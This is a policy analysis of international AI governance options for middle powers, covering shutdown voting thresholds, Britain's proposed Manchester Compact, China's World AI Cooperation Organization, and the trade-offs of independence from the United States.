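Having many independent observers helps because any one of them can miss a violation. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons but ran a secret programme that employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence underestimated the programme's size about tenfold until defectors revealed it.

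An example with invented numbers shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose the organisation has 20 members who make their judgements independently. In a given year, each has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting a shutdown. When there is a real violation, each has a 50% chance of recognising it and voting to act.

| Members needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a real violation |
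|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 6 (30%) | 0.03% | 98% |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost 0% | 41% |
| 20 (consensus) | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

On these assumptions, the 30% threshold works far better than a single switch or a majority vote. But governments do not judge independently. If six members relied on the same forged report, as several states did with the documents about Niger, they could all make the same mistake. Six allies could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute over trade or territory.

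Giving every member access also creates security problems. Spies in any of 20 capitals could look for weaknesses in the shutdown system, and detailed monitoring could expose the design of the models. A member's right to attack a site on its own brings back the danger in the table's first row, although only a few states could use that right, and they would have strong reasons to hesitate before bombing a data centre. The proposal predicts that attacks would come only after milder measures had failed, but it leaves open whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

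The author also expects France to notice when a dangerous system is approaching, because French engineers work in the leading laboratories. But those engineers may have signed confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge would become less useful as AI took over the research. Many smaller countries have few or no such engineers.

### What Britain has offered its partners

Britain's plans are much more modest. On 28 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for closer work with other middle powers. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) named France, Germany and Canada among the partners. Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from how Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos.

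In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) promised to use a July meeting of the international network of institutes, which Britain chairs, to publish best practice on evaluating AI models. Britain would share its research and experience and help allies build their own capabilities. Kendall did not offer them restricted models or unpublished test results, and insisted that the plan would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

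Later agreements added some detail. According to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*, the two governments will cooperate on research, testing and international standards while Germany sets up a national AI safety capability. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) shows that Britain's May agreement with Australia also covers information on emerging capabilities and risks. That information could include an early warning about a particular model, if the developer's terms and the US government allowed it.

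With British methods, a German institute could start testing a new model on the day it gained access, and German officials could judge whether a British result was sound. The methods would not give the institute access to a restricted model.

### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. The plan acquired a name and more content on 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The proposed Manchester Compact has four aims:

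- People can keep AI systems under control, notice when something is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves beneficial purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third aims would address the gap between what companies and governments know. That gap was evident in Burnham's own preparations. Two days before the announcement, the prime minister telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research, access that the leader of a smaller country might not have.

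The AI Security Institute had also briefed Burnham in a letter, which it published, so any government could read it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

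As announced, the Compact would provide for sharing warnings and accounts of incidents, but it would not give other governments model weights, test logs or a right to run their own tests. The announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it or name an office to receive the reports. A developer could therefore tell only its home government and consider that enough. A British cyber security bill is more exact. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would fine those that break its rules. An agreement between states could copy the deadline and require the government that receives a report to warn the others.

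Burnham also offered other countries the institute's capabilities and expertise. If this included testing models on their behalf, a country without a laboratory could ask its own questions about a model instead of waiting for Britain to publish. The latest budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences at home, but it is unclear how much of the institute's time foreign governments would get. Britain would also need access to the newest models, which it cannot count on.

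The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover almost every leading AI developer, which no coalition of middle powers could do alone. But because the G20 normally works by consensus, either country could weaken the text. The US government has already opposed a UN panel that cannot even make recommendations.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that the proposal did not win formal approval in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, the founders include Russia, Brazil,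 Serbia and Cuba. Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan also signed. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. Its stated goal is to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's objectives. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the AI divide.

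In its account, the ministry mentions no duty to exchange test results, incident reports or intelligence, and no power to inspect anything. As described, the organisation is a development body with a role in governance. Members could later make it a shared intelligence body by giving it a testing laboratory or a register of incidents, which its broad mandate would probably allow.

China contrasts its approach with American restrictions. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* compares an open-source approach led by China with an American one based on export controls. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for a country that cannot buy the best American chips or use a restricted American model. But China is also a dominant state with its own reasons to want other countries to use its technology.

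Whether the organisation narrows the gap or shifts dependence to China will depend on what it provides. If it helped engineers in Tanzania download an open-weight Chinese model, run it on local computers and test it in Kiswahili, Tanzania would keep the model and the skills even after a quarrel with China. If it instead gave Tanzanian ministries cheap access to a model running in China, the Chinese government could cut them off, just as the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June. Even then, a second supplier could help Tanzania bargain with the first.

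Learning about China itself would be harder. The organisation's staff, working in Shanghai, would need to test unreleased Chinese models and publish unfavourable results. China's influence over the budget, senior appointments and voting would show how independent the staff were. Giving every member the raw test results, as the nuclear test-ban organisation does with its data, would reassure members more than a statement of independence in the founding agreement.

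Signing the agreement does not necessarily place a country in a Chinese bloc. Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are among the populous countries that a middle-power coalition might need, and they could reasonably want to belong to both the coalition and the World AI Cooperation Organization. Other coalition members might then hesitate to share findings about China with them.

### What middle powers could bring

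Schwab and colleagues point out that the term "middle power" has no settled definition. The countries it usually covers have very different strengths, and together they have more to trade than their share of computing power suggests.

| What they have | What it could do for a coalition | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory chips | Sales records could show where new computing power is going, and a threat to stop supplies would give members leverage | Freedom from American export rules, and security for Taiwan without American support |
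| Large markets | Members could make incident reports and outside tests a condition of sale | Equally good models to buy elsewhere |
| Experienced evaluators, especially in Britain | They could test models for members without laboratories | Guaranteed access to the newest models |
| Diplomatic reach | Members could bring rivals together and propose common rules | Power to make the United States or China comply |

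Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries to find one or two specialist areas where they have leverage and protect their companies in those areas from foreign takeover. Countries could also offer their specialist capabilities to frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also lists strong data protection and a reliable rule of law among the middle powers' assets. Companies might be more willing to give confidential records to a body in a country with independent courts than to one run by a rival government. The paper also proposes that these countries pool some of their research and training so that they can reach the frontier themselves. If they succeeded, their evaluators would at least know from experience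 how frontier developers work.

The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* credits the Netherlands and South Korea with leading worldwide consultations on military AI, which produced declarations on human control. But it says such efforts are mostly disjointed and reactive because great powers and large companies want to exploit AI for their own advantage.

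### Whether a separate coalition would cost too much

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, should help the United States. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, probably leaving other countries far behind. But it thinks China has a real chance of winning the race, so the United States needs its allies. These democracies could offer their support and bargain for a share of the benefits. If they formed a rival bloc, they could lose the American government's goodwill just when it was most valuable.

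A coalition that angered Washington could quickly lose access to both American models and American intelligence. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers cannot build frontier systems themselves, and that a country defending itself with weaker AI than its attackers have is unacceptably exposed. Yet under the agreement that Amadori et al. propose, members would themselves restrict American AI services. Australia, which depends heavily on American intelligence, would risk far more than it could gain from a shared office of AI analysts.

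Supporters of more independence reply that loyalty has not guaranteed access. Britain, one of America's closest allies, missed the early test of a new Mythos model. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) concludes that relying only on closeness to the United States looks less sensible every day. It also describes how Britain resisted pressure, keeping its tax on digital services and banning social media for under-16s, even though the US Embassy warned that the new rules would burden American companies.

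Companies can withdraw support too. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes a Ukrainian sea drone attack on Russian warships in 2022. The drones lost their connection because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate it in the area. Ukraine could not compel him to change that decision.

Allies bargaining with Washington would have leverage while the United States needed their help against China, but much less once it had won. They would need commitments that were hard to reverse, such as computing power on their own territory or models they could keep running without American permission, because an American president could easily abandon a promise of future generosity.

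Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, accepts that American volatility makes dependence risky but dismisses half-measures as "sovereignty theatre" and argues that countries that want real independence have to compete at the frontier. This is a strong argument against spending billions on a second-rate national model, but a weaker one against a shared intelligence body, because a country can use a warning about a dangerous model without owning a better one.

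Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers work within American-led initiatives where their interests match Washington's and build independent capacity where they need it. Members of a coalition could follow this approach by requiring developers that sell in their markets to report serious incidents, using one definition and one deadline. They could then exchange the reports under their own rules. American companies might object to the paperwork, but Washington would have less reason to cut off intelligence over a reporting requirement than over an embargo on chips.
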